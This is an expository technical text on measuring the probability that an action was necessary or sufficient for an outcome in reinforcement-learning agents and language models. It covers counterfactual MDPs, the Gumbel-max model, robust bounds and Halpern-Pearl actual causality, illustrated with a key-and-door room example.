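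With more than two actions, observational records can rule out a conclusion that experiments seem to support. In their paper on nonbinary treatments, Li and Pearl imagine a patient who wants to know the probability that he would die after surgery, see no change after chemotherapy and recover after radiation. Records of 900 patients who chose their own treatment show that this probability is at most about 10 per cent, although the combination seems likely from trials, where each result occurs in 61 to 71 per cent of patients given that treatment. Any patient who would respond in all three ways must have had the result listed for the treatment he chose, and only 89 of the 900 patients did.

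### How necessary the key was in the original room

In the original room, the key is necessary for the reward only when the door is closed. This example assumes that the door is closed half the time and that the lock works. If a coin flip determines whether an agent gets the key, the door is closed in half the successes with the key, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.5. The idealised agent A takes the key only when the door is closed, so its PN is 1.

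The real agent A is less selective. Déletang and colleagues found that it takes the key with probability 0.998 when the door is closed and 0.513 when the door is open. The door is therefore closed in a fraction 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.513), or about 0.66, of the episodes in which A takes the key, and this is roughly its PN. (The paper doesn't calculate PN.) Applying the bounds above to the published success rates gives nearly the same result, 0.65 to 0.68. If further training stopped A from picking up keys it didn't need, PN would rise towards 1 without any change to the room.

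Once we know the state of the door, PN is close to 1 if it was closed and close to 0 if it was open. These figures are all correct, but the 0.66 summarises how A uses keys across many episodes, so it would be a poor explanation of one episode whose log shows an open door.

PNS does not depend on how often the agent takes the key, or when. It is 0.5 for both idealised agents, because the reward depends on taking the key in every room with a closed door, whether or not the agent actually takes it.

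Agents A and B have almost the same PN, but for different reasons. A's is high because A tends to take the key when it is needed. B nearly always takes the key, so we would expect its PN to be 0.5. The bounds instead put it between 0.66 and 0.67, because B got the reward only 33.4 per cent of the time when the experimenters kept it from the key, which is less often than the door was open. Either B does badly without a key even in some rooms where the door is open, or the 33.4 per cent is a poor estimate.

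PS is harder to measure for these agents because it concerns episodes in which the agent leaves the key and fails. Agent A has only about three such episodes in a thousand.

### High necessity with low sufficiency, and the reverse

Suppose an agent needs a key to open a locked door, and a guard behind the door lets it reach the reward one time in ten. Without the key, the agent never succeeds. If the key is assigned at random, PN is 1, because no success would have happened without the key. PS is 0.1, because giving the agent a key would prevent only a tenth of the failures that occur without one. The other failures would still happen because the agent also needs the guard's permission.

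Now remove the guard and leave the door open in nine rooms out of ten. With the key the agent always succeeds, and without it it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so PN is 0.1 and PS is 1. The key would have rescued every failure, but it deserves little credit for the successes, most of which would have happened anyway. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) describes the same contrast: a necessary cause may need the help of other factors, and a sufficient cause may not be required at all. (A low PN can also arise because a second action would have done the same job, a case that calls for looking at causes jointly.)

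The experimenters set the door themselves, so we can apply the bounds for an unconfounded cause to the rates at which agent A takes the key. Here the cause is a closed door and the outcome is taking the key. PS is above 0.99, so when the door was open and A left the key, closing the door would almost certainly have made A take it. PN is about 0.49, so when the door was closed and A took the key, it would have done so about half the time even if the door had been open. For agent B, PN is below 0.01, so when it took the key with the door closed, it would almost always have done so with the door open too.

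Whether PN or PS is more useful depends on who needs the information. Tian and Pearl associate PN with lawsuits, where the question is whether a harm would have happened anyway, and PS with policy, where the question is how an exposure would affect people who have so far avoided it. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) similarly argues that people who govern online communities need different kinds of information, some provided by PN and others by PS.

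A high PS is not enough to justify forcing the action every time. In the second mix for the jammed door, PS is 1, so using the key would bring success in every episode that fails without it. But it would also cause failure in the 20 per cent of episodes that succeed only without the key.

### Use with trained agents

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compute PN and PS for the actions of a trained reinforcement-learning agent. The available methods measure related quantities. Kekić and colleagues, for example, estimate how shifts in the actions change the average reward. *PAPO-VLA* (2026), a method for training models that control robots from images and instructions, defines a "causal necessity" score as the drop in expected reward when a slightly different action replaces the original one, or zero if the reward doesn't drop. A comparable calculation for the jammed door would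 give 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5, which is the average effect. PN is higher, at least 0.625, because it counts only the episodes that succeeded with the key.

*CausalFlow* (2026) comes closer for language-model agents. It replaces one step of a failed run, re-executes the later steps and looks for replacements that turn the failure into a success. This tests whether the step was necessary for the failure, but it yields a repair for one run, not a probability for a population of runs. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) looks for the actual causes of an outcome among several agents' actions. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (2022) derives bounds on counterfactuals for processes with many steps and hidden states.

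*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) computes a version of the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) for trained predictors. It treats the predictor as the causal system and changes its inputs directly, so it doesn't have to infer unobservable outcomes. The same approach might help explain why a policy chose an action, since an analyst can give the policy any input. It would not show whether the action was necessary for the reward, because that also depends on the environment.

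With a simulator that reproduces the noise, the analyst could estimate PN directly instead of bounding it. They would collect episodes in which the agent took the key and got the reward, replay each with the same noise but the key out of reach, and count how many fail. For PS, they would collect episodes in which the agent left the key and failed, replay each with the same noise but the key in hand, and count how many succeed.

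The replays would have to be faithful, and few researchers check this. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) used two language models to classify 41 papers on the failures of language-model agents. One model found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and let the same agent continue, and the other found three. A common alternative is to have a person or a model read finished transcripts and name what went wrong, but this can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it.

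Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested replays on 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state left out the position in the stream of random numbers, so the copies all drew the same numbers as one another but not the same as the original run. Saving that position too made all the copies match the original. The mismatches never changed the final result in this test, where a fixed script that retried failed tools stood in for the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether a model that reacts to each failure would have reached a different result.

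## How far counterfactual answers can be trusted when the source of chance is unknown

A faithful replay needs the original noise, which an analyst rarely has outside a simulator. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment. It can estimate an MDP from the records of many patients, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and treatment. But many mechanisms produce the same probabilities, and they can imply different outcomes for this patient under the other treatment.

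*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows this with two actions and four possible next states. The states can be pictured as four tiles on a slippery floor. An agent that steps north lands on tiles 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. If it steps east, the probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In one episode it stepped north and landed on tile 2. Where would it have landed if it had stepped east?

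One mechanism divides the line from 0 to 1 into stretches for tiles 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order, each as long as the tile's probability. It then draws a random number U and picks the tile whose stretch contains U. Since the agent landed on tile 2, U was between 0.25 and 0.5. For a step east, that part of the line belongs to tile 3, so the agent would certainly have landed there. A second mechanism uses the order 1, 2, 4, 3. U was again between 0.25 and 0.5, but for a step east that part of the line belongs to tile 4. The two mechanisms give contradictory answers, and no experiment can tell them apart because both reproduce the MDP exactly.

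Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, cover every possible mechanism by treating each value of the noise as a complete lookup table, which lists the next state for every combination of state and action. A mechanism then assigns a probability to each table, and any assignment that reproduces the MDP's transition probabilities is allowed. The jammed door from the last section has two actions and two outcomes, so it has four tables, which are the four types of episode. A room with 16 tiles and four moves has 16^64 tables, or about 10^77.

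### The counterfactual MDP

To reason about a whole episode, researchers build a counterfactual MDP, which is the original MDP adjusted to the luck of one observed episode. It has the same states, actions and rewards, and it starts where the episode started. If the agent was in state s_t at step t, took action a_t and reached s_{t+1}, the new transition probabilities for that step are

- P̃_t(s′ | s, a) = P(S(t+1)_{S(t)=s, A(t)=a} = s′ | S(t) = s_t, A(t) = a_t, S(t+1) = s_{t+1})

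A counterfactual transition probability is the probability that the agent would have reached s′ from state s with action a, given what actually happened at that step. Repeating the recorded action in the recorded state leads to the recorded next state with probability 1. For any other state or action, the probability depends on the mechanism. The probabilities also change from step to step, because each step had its own random draw. An analyst can search the MDP with these probabilities for actions that would have turned out better.

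The uncertainty grows as steps accumulate. Suppose an agent used a key on three jammed doors in a row and got through all of them. At each door, the probability that the key was necessary (PN) is between 0.625 and 0.875. The probability that it was necessary at all three is between 0.625³ and 0.875³, or about 0.24 and 0.67, so the width of the range grows from 0.25 to 0.43.

The same thing happens in GridWorld, one of Lally and colleagues' test environments. An agent crosses a board of 16 tiles to a goal in the opposite corner while avoiding a fire in the middle. It moves in its chosen direction with probability p, and otherwise in a random direction. Under two assumptions that narrow the ranges slightly, the range for a single counterfactual transition probability was on average 0.08 wide when p = 0.9 and 0.55 wide when p = 0.4.

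In a follow-up from October 2026, Lally and colleagues used these ranges to calculate how much total reward a good policy would have earned in 100 episodes of a poor policy. With p = 0.9, the total was between 249 and 387 on average. With p = 0.4, it was between −192 and 102, so it could have been either negative or positive.

### The Gumbel-max model

Many researchers avoid these ranges by assuming one particular mechanism. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for this purpose and which Tsirtsis and colleagues use in their search for better actions. At each step it works as follows:

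1. Give every possible next state a score, the logarithm of its probability.
2. Add a separate random number g to each score. To draw g, take a number u at random between 0 and 1 and calculate −log(−log u). Numbers drawn in this way follow what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution.
3. The state with the highest total becomes the next state.

Each state then wins with exactly the probability specified by the MDP. For a counterfactual, we keep the random numbers and change the scores to those for the other action. Because we did not observe the random numbers, we draw many sets of them and keep only those in which the state that actually followed wins under the original scores. Applying the new scores to these sets shows how likely each counterfactual outcome is.

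For the jammed door, success has probability 0.8 with the key and 0.3 without it. With the key, the scores are −0.22 for success and −1.61 for failure, so the agent succeeds unless the noise adds over 1.39 more to failure than to success. Without the key, the scores are −1.20 for success and −0.36 for failure, so the agent succeeds only if the noise adds over 0.85 more to success than to failure. The key was necessary if the noise fell between these limits, which happens in half of all episodes. The agent succeeds with the key in 80 per cent of episodes, so PN is 0.5 / 0.8, or exactly 0.625.

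Oberst and Sontag chose this mechanism because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred, and let p be the probabilities under the real action and p′ those under the imagined one. Then

- if p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j, outcome j has counterfactual probability 0

The outcome can change from i to j only if the imagined action multiplies j's probability by more than it multiplies i's. The Gumbel-max model guarantees this because it keeps the noise fixed. Outcome i originally had a higher total of score plus noise than j, so j's total can exceed i's only if j's score rises relative to i's.

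On the slippery floor, stepping east instead of north leaves the probability of tile 2 unchanged and lowers that of tile 3. Stability therefore rules out the first mechanism, which moved the agent from tile 2 to tile 3. It allows a move to tile 4, whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5. In the Gumbel-max model, the agent would land on tile 2 under either action in 19 per cent of episodes, and after a step north in 25 per cent. An agent that stepped north and landed on tile 2 would therefore have landed there again with probability 0.77 had it stepped east, and on tile 4 with probability 0.23.

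### Why stability is an assumption

Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can test the stability assumption, although it sounds reasonable. Any mechanism that reproduces the transition probabilities fits the data equally well, whether or not it is stable.

Stability fails in the second mix of jammed doors from the last section, where 70 per cent of doors open only with the key, 20 per cent only without it and 10 per cent either way. Since the key raises the chance of success, stability requires that every agent that got through without the key would also have got through with it, but two thirds of them would have been stuck.

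Comparing average predictions with experiments doesn't show which mechanism is right. Lally and colleagues used recorded episodes of one policy to estimate the reward of another in GridWorld, and the Gumbel-max estimate came close to the true value. But any mechanism that matches the MDP should pass this test. In the jammed-door example, both mixes imply that 30 per cent of agents with the key would have succeeded without it. The mixes differ only in which agents these are. In the first, all of them also succeeded with the key, while in the second, most of them failed with it.

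Stability doesn't single out the Gumbel-max model either. Lally and colleagues describe a case where the agent moved to state 1, when the probabilities of moving to states 0, 1 and 2 were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From a different starting state, the probabilities would have been 0.4 for state 0 and 0.6 for state 2. States 0 and 2 were equally likely in the real episode and neither occurred, so the episode gives no reason to favour either. Yet the Gumbel-max model changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. This shift comes from the shape of the noise distribution, and stability alone would allow any probability from 0 to 1 for either state.

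A doubtful counterfactual can still be useful if someone checks it. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a new treatment policy on their records, with glucose levels and diabetes left out. Standard estimates and the average over counterfactual episodes both favored the new policy over the original, but it did worse when they ran it in the simulator. They also used the counterfactuals to pick out individual patients who had died and supposedly would have lived under the new policy. One such patient's full chart showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Checking this incorrect counterfactual recovery led the researchers to the policy's flaw.

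### Bounds over every compatible model

Instead of choosing a mechanism, Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any compatible mechanism allows. Earlier methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the size of the MDP. For MDPs without hidden confounders, they prove that the answer reduces to short formulas. Let r be the ordinary probability of the transition that occurred, and m the ordinary probability of the outcome we are asking about, under the imagined state and action. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

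- max(0, [m − (1 − r)] / r) and min(1, m / r)

The limits depend on how much of m falls on the noise values that would produce the observed transition, which together have probability r. The upper limit is reached when as much of m as possible falls on these values, and the lower limit when as little as possible does. For the jammed door, r is 0.8 and m, the chance of failure without the key, is 0.7, which gives the familiar range for PN of 0.625 to 0.875.

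Under these formulas, transition probabilities constrain counterfactual answers least for surprising events, which are the events people most often want explained. If the observed transition was very likely, the range of possible counterfactual probabilities is narrow, because almost all values of the noise would have produced that transition. But if a one-in-ten mishap occurred and the alternative action usually leads to a mishap half the time, the probability that the alternative would also have led to a mishap on that occasion could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

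To narrow the ranges, Lally and colleagues add stability and a second assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, which has two parts:

- The outcome that occurred cannot be less likely in the counterfactual than it ordinarily is under the imagined state and action.
- An outcome that could have occurred but didn't cannot be more likely in the counterfactual than it ordinarily is there.

In the example with three states, these rules keep the probabilities at exactly 0.4 and 0.6. Counterfactual monotonicity is different from the monotonicity that Tian and Pearl use, which says that an action never turns a success into a failure. For the jammed door, the assumptions give these results:

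| Assumption | PN for the key |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| Stability, applied to the observed step | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 0.625 to 0.70 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.625 |

The upper limit drops to 0.70 because an agent that succeeded with the key must now have at least the ordinary 30 per cent chance of succeeding without it. Stability alone has no effect here, because removing the key makes failure more likely, and stability allows the outcome to change in that case.

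Oberst and Sontag proved that stability implies Tian and Pearl's monotonicity when there are two actions and two outcomes, which would fix PN at 0.625. Their theorem requires stability for everything the agent might have done and seen, including a success without the key. Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the step that occurred, a success with the key, so this result does not conflict with the theorem.

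Counterfactual monotonicity can fail for the same reason as stability. In the second mix, an agent that succeeded with the key probably faced a door that only the key could open, so its chance of succeeding without the key is 0.125 rather than the ordinary 0.3. Lally and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that observations should inform our beliefs, but an observed success can be evidence that the alternative would have failed. They let users drop either assumption if an expert thinks it doesn't hold.

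Dropping the two assumptions often widens the ranges only slightly. In GridWorld with p = 0.4, the average width was 0.552 with both assumptions, 0.638 with stability alone and 0.646 with neither. In a simulated sepsis task, it was 0.138 with both and 0.140 with neither. Lally and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions don't exclude too many mechanisms. The small differences also mean that most of the uncertainty remains under both assumptions.

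### When the probabilities are estimates too

So far we have treated the transition probabilities as known. The October 2026 paper by Lally and colleagues replaces each one with a confidence interval calculated from recorded episodes. It finds the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across every set of transition probabilities within these intervals and every mechanism compatible with them. If the intervals contain all the true transition probabilities with 90 per cent confidence, the counterfactual ranges contain the true answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, provided the assumptions about the mechanism hold. The method also requires that the analyst knows which transitions are possible and that there are no hidden confounders.

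Suppose we know only that the agent gets through the jammed door between 70 and 90 per cent of the time with the key, and between 20 and 40 per cent without it. If we assume stability and counterfactual monotonicity, the range for PN widens from 0.625–0.70 to 0.43–0.80. More data would narrow the range again, but never make it narrower than the original, because the remaining uncertainty is about the mechanism.

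The GridWorld results show the same pattern. With exact transition probabilities and p = 0.9, the good policy's reward was between 249 and 387. With probabilities estimated from 10,000 recorded episodes, the range was 183 to 398, and with a million episodes it was 241 to 389.

The researchers then used the ranges to choose actions. For each observed episode, they looked for the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable counterfactual MDP within the ranges. They compared it with a policy that assumed the Gumbel-max model, using transition probabilities estimated from 100,000 episodes for both. Besides GridWorld, the test environments were Frozen Lake, where an agent fetches a frisbee while avoiding holes in the ice, and Aircraft, where a plane has to avoid another plane. These are the average worst-case rewards over 100 observed episodes in each environment:

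| Environment | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.6 | −4.80 |
| Aircraft | −24.6 | −78.3 |

The direction of these results is expected, because only the robust policy was designed to do well in the worst case. The size of the gap is more informative. In Frozen Lake, advice that looks good under the Gumbel-max model can lead to a loss on average if the real mechanism is unfavourable, though the results don't show that it is. In the earlier paper, Lally and colleagues also tried mechanisms drawn at random from those allowed, and for one disastrous sepsis episode the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

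The worst case may also be too pessimistic, because the October method bounds each transition separately and so may combine probabilities from mechanisms that could not all be true at once. The guarantees are therefore safe but sometimes stricter than necessary.

### The fewest changes that would have helped

An explanation of a failure should ideally point to a few actions, not a whole new policy. Lally and colleagues therefore define a minimal robust counterfactual intervention. Given an episode whose total reward fell below some threshold, it is a policy that

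- changes at most k of the recorded actions, however the episode unfolds,
- has an expected total reward of at least the threshold, even in the worst case, and
- uses the smallest k for which any policy can do this.

They find it by working backwards from the last step while keeping track of how many changes are left. Once the changes run out, the agent must repeat the recorded action at each remaining step, even if it is somewhere else. The method therefore tests corrections to a recorded series of moves. It doesn't predict how the agent would have reacted to the first correction. As we saw with the key, that reaction can lead to a different result.

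In one GridWorld episode, the agent walked into the fire. With one change allowed, the policy alters the second action and moves the agent back towards the start. Most of the counterfactual episodes then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. With two changes allowed, the policy instead alters the action that led into the fire, and over 60 per cent of the episodes reach the goal. So which action we call the mistake depends on whether we ask how the agent could have survived or how it could have reached the goal.

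With a single action and a yes-or-no outcome, the method reduces to a question about the probability of sufficiency (PS). Suppose an agent left the key and failed to open the jammed door. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected reward from taking the key instead is PS, which is at least 0.714. Taking the key therefore qualifies at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.75, although the true PS might exceed both.

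A robust intervention is thus a set of changes that would have been sufficient, on average, under every mechanism considered. Its link to necessity is weaker, because "minimal" means only that no smaller number of changes is guaranteed to work, and fewer might have been enough under the real mechanism. Applied in reverse to a successful episode, the method finds the fewest changes that would have made it fail, which shows which actions the success depended on. Lally and colleagues compare both versions to actual causes, the minimal sets of facts on which an outcome depends in a particular case.

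The Gumbel-max model often gave fewer changes than the robust method, especially in Aircraft and in GridWorld with p = 0.9. Someone who relied on that model might conclude that changing one action would have prevented a failure, when this is true only for some of the mechanisms that fit the data.

### The dispute over language models

A language model samples each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so we again have to decide how to treat the randomness when we ask what it would have written after a different prompt.

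In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) build the Gumbel-max model into the program that chooses the tokens, and store the state of its random number generator at each step. They can then change part of a text and regenerate the rest with the same noise. In their illustration, a model generates a sentence giving its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the noise stays the same, the new continuation refers to lavender, so the sentence keeps its structure. With new noise, the continuation might be completely different.

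In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use the same mechanism but infer the noise from a finished text. They study how the text would have read if someone had altered the model, and find that edits meant to change one thing, such as how the model treats gender, also change unrelated passages. They acknowledge that other mechanisms would fit the model's probabilities equally well, and defend their choice mainly by its long use in research on human decisions.

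Chatzi and colleagues' counterfactual answers deserve more trust than Ravfogel and colleagues'. Chatzi and colleagues regenerate a text with a program that uses the Gumbel-max model to choose tokens, and they have the noise it used. Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise behind a text, so their answer is correct only if the text came from a program that chooses tokens in this way.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that hidden noise is unnecessary. If we treat the choice of each token as truly random, there is no noise to carry over from the original run, and we can find out what the model might have written by running it again on the new prompt. This works even for commercial models with secret inner workings.

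The two approaches can disagree widely. Suppose a language model picks one of 1,000 equally likely answers, and a change to the prompt leaves all the probabilities the same. Under the Gumbel-max model, the language model would certainly have given the same answer to the new prompt, whereas on Beckers's account the chance of this is one in 1,000.

Beckers regards the Gumbel-max method as adding a preference for outputs close to the original, which is useful for some purposes. But people seeking counterfactual explanations often want a small change to the prompt that produces a very different output, and this preference makes such changes harder to find. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) likewise points out that the method always raises the probability of the observed token.

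Beckers also objects to using whatever random numbers a computer produced. If a program sets its seed from the clock, then what it "would have written" depends on when we imagine asking, which has nothing to do with the prompt. Beckers objects to the Gumbel-max model that Chatzi and colleagues use because it does more than enforce stability, as the shift to 0.35 and 0.65 in the three-state example shows. We can enforce stability without hidden noise by setting the probabilities of the outcomes it forbids to zero and rescaling the rest.

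Beckers suggests extending this approach to MDPs, but the rule of running the model again doesn't carry over. Every token a language model writes depends on all the text so far, so changing the prompt changes the context for every later token. In an MDP, an altered episode can return to a recorded state and action, and the recorded outcome is still evidence of what would happen there.

In the jammed-door example, changing the action creates a new situation, so Beckers's approach would give a PN of 0.70, as Galhotra and Halpern's independence assumption does. Either can be wrong if how badly the door is jammed affects what happens both with and without the key.

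## When several features or actions jointly cause the behaviour

Suppose either a red key or a blue key opens the closed door in the key room. The agent picks up both, opens the door and collects the reward. If we replay the episode with either key removed, the agent opens the door with the other. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore zero for each key, even though the agent needed at least one of them to get in.

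Philosophers call this overdetermination. It also causes problems for replays that change one step to repair a failed run. If a customer-service agent refunds the wrong order and emails the wrong customer, and either mistake is enough to fail the task, correcting only one of them doesn't fix the run, so neither step appears to matter.

If we treat taking both keys as a single action, its PN is 1. Taking both keys and a worthless coin also has a PN of 1, so we need a rule that leaves out the coin.

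### Conditions for an actual cause

The theory of actual causes supplies such a rule. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, use a definition that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005. It lets us change some other facts before we test the suspected cause. These other facts form the witness set, W. With the noise fixed, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

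1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and values w for a witness set W, such that
   - (a) the outcome disappears when X = x′ and W = w, and
   - (b) the outcome remains when X = x, whichever members of W we set to their values in w and whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies conditions 1 and 2.

To test the red key, let the witness be the blue key, and let w be the agent leaving it behind. Condition 1 holds because the agent took the red key and got the reward. Condition 2(a) holds because, with the blue key left behind, the agent can't get in without the red one. Condition 2(b) holds because an agent with the red key gets in whether or not it also has the blue key. Condition 3 holds because X contains only one fact. The red key is therefore an actual cause of the reward, and by the same reasoning so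 is the blue key. The pair satisfies conditions 1 and 2 with an empty witness set, but it fails condition 3 because each key alone satisfies conditions 1 and 2.

Condition 2(b) excludes the coin. If we choose both keys as witnesses and leave both behind, the agent fails without the coin, which satisfies 2(a). But it also fails with the coin, so 2(b) doesn't hold.

Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition, from 2001, tests 2(b) only with the whole witness set at its chosen values. Suppose an agent opens a door with its only key. It has also picked up a crowbar that could force the door, but its policy never uses the crowbar. For the witnesses, we take away the key and make the agent use any crowbar it has. The door now opens only if the agent picked up the crowbar, so the 2001 definition counts picking it up as a cause of the door opening. The 2005 definition also tests 2(b) with only some of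 the witnesses changed, such as when we take away the key but leave the crowbar unused. The door then stays shut, so picking up the crowbar is not a cause under the 2005 definition.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revised the definition again, requiring witnesses to keep their actual values. Since the blue key has to stay in the agent's hand, removing the red key alone never keeps the door shut, and neither key is an actual cause by itself. The pair is the actual cause, and each key is part of it. The versions differ in what counts as a cause here, but under all of them both keys matter and the coin doesn't.

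### Degrees of responsibility

To measure how close a cause came to being decisive, Nashed and colleagues use a score that Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004:

- responsibility = 1 / (1 + |W|)

|W| is the number of witnesses, and we use the smallest set that works. For the red key we had to change one other fact, so its responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If the agent had taken only the red key, the witness set would be empty and the responsibility would be 1. With ten interchangeable keys it would be 1/10. The minimal robust interventions from the last section give a similar answer in another form: making this episode fail would take two changes.

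Responsibilities need not add up to 1. If the lock needed both keys, removing either would keep the door shut, so each would have a responsibility of 1. Responsibility also depends on unused backups, so an agent that collects eight spare keys lowers the responsibility of the two it already had, although the door opens in the same way. This matters when several agents share the blame for an outcome. Nashed and colleagues note that research on decentralised decision-making has adapted the definitions because an agent can manipulate its own degree of responsibility.

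Which actions count as causes also depends on the level of detail in the causal model. Suppose the agent always tries the red key first, so it never uses the blue key. If the model records only which keys the agent took, both keys are still causes. If it also records which key the agent turned, we can hold fixed that the blue key never turned. The door then stays shut without the red key, while removing the blue key changes nothing, so only the red key is a cause.

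The red key's responsibility now depends on how we count. Nashed and colleagues' formula counts every witness, which gives 1/2. But *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes Chockler and Halpern's score as counting only the variables that we shift from their actual values. The blue key actually stayed unturned, so we have shifted nothing and the red key's responsibility is 1. This seems the better answer, because the red key alone caused the outcome.

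### Asking the policy directly

So far we have looked for causes of the reward. If we want to know why the agent chose an action, the task is easier in one respect. A trained policy is a function that an analyst can run on any input. To find out whether a feature of the state was necessary for the action, we change that feature, run the policy again and see whether the action changes. To find out whether the feature was sufficient, we keep it and vary the others. Neither test requires a guess about the environment's noise, because the environment doesn't have to respond. (If the policy has a memory, the analyst must supply that as an input as well, and if it chooses at random, the analyst can compare the probabilities of its actions.)

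Actions, like outcomes, can be overdetermined. Suppose a cautious car brakes if the light is red or a pedestrian is ahead. When both conditions hold, either is sufficient for braking and neither is necessary. If a reckless car brakes only when both hold, each condition is necessary but not sufficient. Four queries, one for each combination of light and pedestrian, are enough to distinguish the two policies.

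### States the agent could never reach

An analyst who is free to choose inputs can choose states that the environment's rules make impossible. In the key room, an analyst could enter a state in which the agent is holding the key and the same key is lying on the floor. The policy will still return an action, but, as with a blurred game screen, training did nothing to shape it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) gives the example of moving a goal whose position the environment's rules keep fixed.

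They also warn that two states can have similar features even though the agent needs many moves to get from one to the other. For example, "at the door with the key" differs from "at the door without the key" in one feature, but the agent may need twenty moves to fetch the key and come back.

*RACCER* (2023) therefore favours altered states that the agent can reach by following its own policy. One of its examples also has a red and a blue key. An explanation might say that the agent would have gone to the door if it had first collected the red key. This is misleading if the policy prefers the blue key, because the agent would rarely be in that situation. Comparing features can also make a nearby state look remote, for example when a few things outside the agent's control have changed without affecting its choice.

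How much reachability matters depends on what the explanation is for. States an agent never visits are of little use for explaining its normal behaviour. But a search restricted to states the agent usually visits would have missed agent A's reliance on the floor in the grass-and-sand maze, which appeared only in mazes outside its training. Those mazes still obeyed the environment's rules, which seems a sensible minimum for such a test.

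### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Machine-learning researchers often call an altered input a counterfactual explanation. Given an input x and the model's output y, they look for the most similar input x′ that produces a different output y′. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an early method by Wachter and colleagues, which minimises

- λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, d measures the distance between the inputs, and λ weights the penalty for a wrong output. A rejected loan applicant might learn from such a search that a slightly higher income would have been enough for approval. Dong and colleagues note that most of this work concerns classifiers and that research on agents is relatively limited.

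Pearl's counterfactual follows a change through the whole episode with the same noise, whereas a search for the nearest input that changes the action alters the state at a single step. Suppose agent A is standing next to the key at step 5 with the door closed, and it picks the key up. The nearest input that changes its action might be the same state with only the door changed to open, where A would turn towards the door. But if the door had been open from the start of the episode, A might have walked straight to it and not been near the key at step 5.

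Gajcin and Dusparic place counterfactual explanations in the third layer of Pearl's hierarchy, which is right in a narrow sense. A deterministic policy has no noise of its own to carry over, so running it on x′ shows what it would have done if its input had been x′, but not what could have made the input x′ or what else would then have been different. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, warn that researchers use the word "counterfactual" in both this narrow sense and the fuller one.

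Gajcin and Dusparic want explanations of agents to cover more than state features. An agent's action can also depend on its current goal, its preference among objectives, an unexpected event or a social rule. For example, a self-driving taxi may take a long route because it is collecting another passenger. If the policy takes the goal as an input, an analyst can test the goal's effect directly by changing it. Otherwise the goal is implicit in the policy, and testing its effect may require training another agent.

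### Causes in the state and causes in the world model

Nashed and colleagues apply the theory of actual causes to agents' actions, using two causal models. In the first, state features determine the state, which determines the action. This model keeps the policy fixed and supports explanations such as "the agent went to the key because the door was closed". It omits the links between features that Wang and colleagues included in their scores, so the analyst can change any feature without affecting the others, which can produce impossible states.

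The other model covers how a planner works out its policy. Rewards and transition probabilities determine the value of each state, and the values determine the action:

- V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

T gives the transition probabilities, R gives the rewards, and γ sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. The analyst keeps the current state fixed, changes a reward or a transition probability, solves the equation again and checks whether the action changes. In the key room, this could show that the agent fetches the key because the reward behind the door is large enough to justify the detour.

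They demonstrate both models on a simulated robot that can travel to four goals and stop for repairs. In one state the robot goes left, and the only features responsible are its location and the fact that this location is neither a repair point nor a hazard. In another state, the time left before a breakdown gets the highest score, because the robot would break down on the way if it went directly to the nearest goal.

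The model of rewards also revealed a mistake in the robot's objective. When repairs carried a small penalty, the rewards at two goals were causes of the robot going left. When the experimenters instead gave a small reward for repairs, the reward at one of those goals was no longer a cause, because the robot could keep collecting the repair reward and would never visit that goal.

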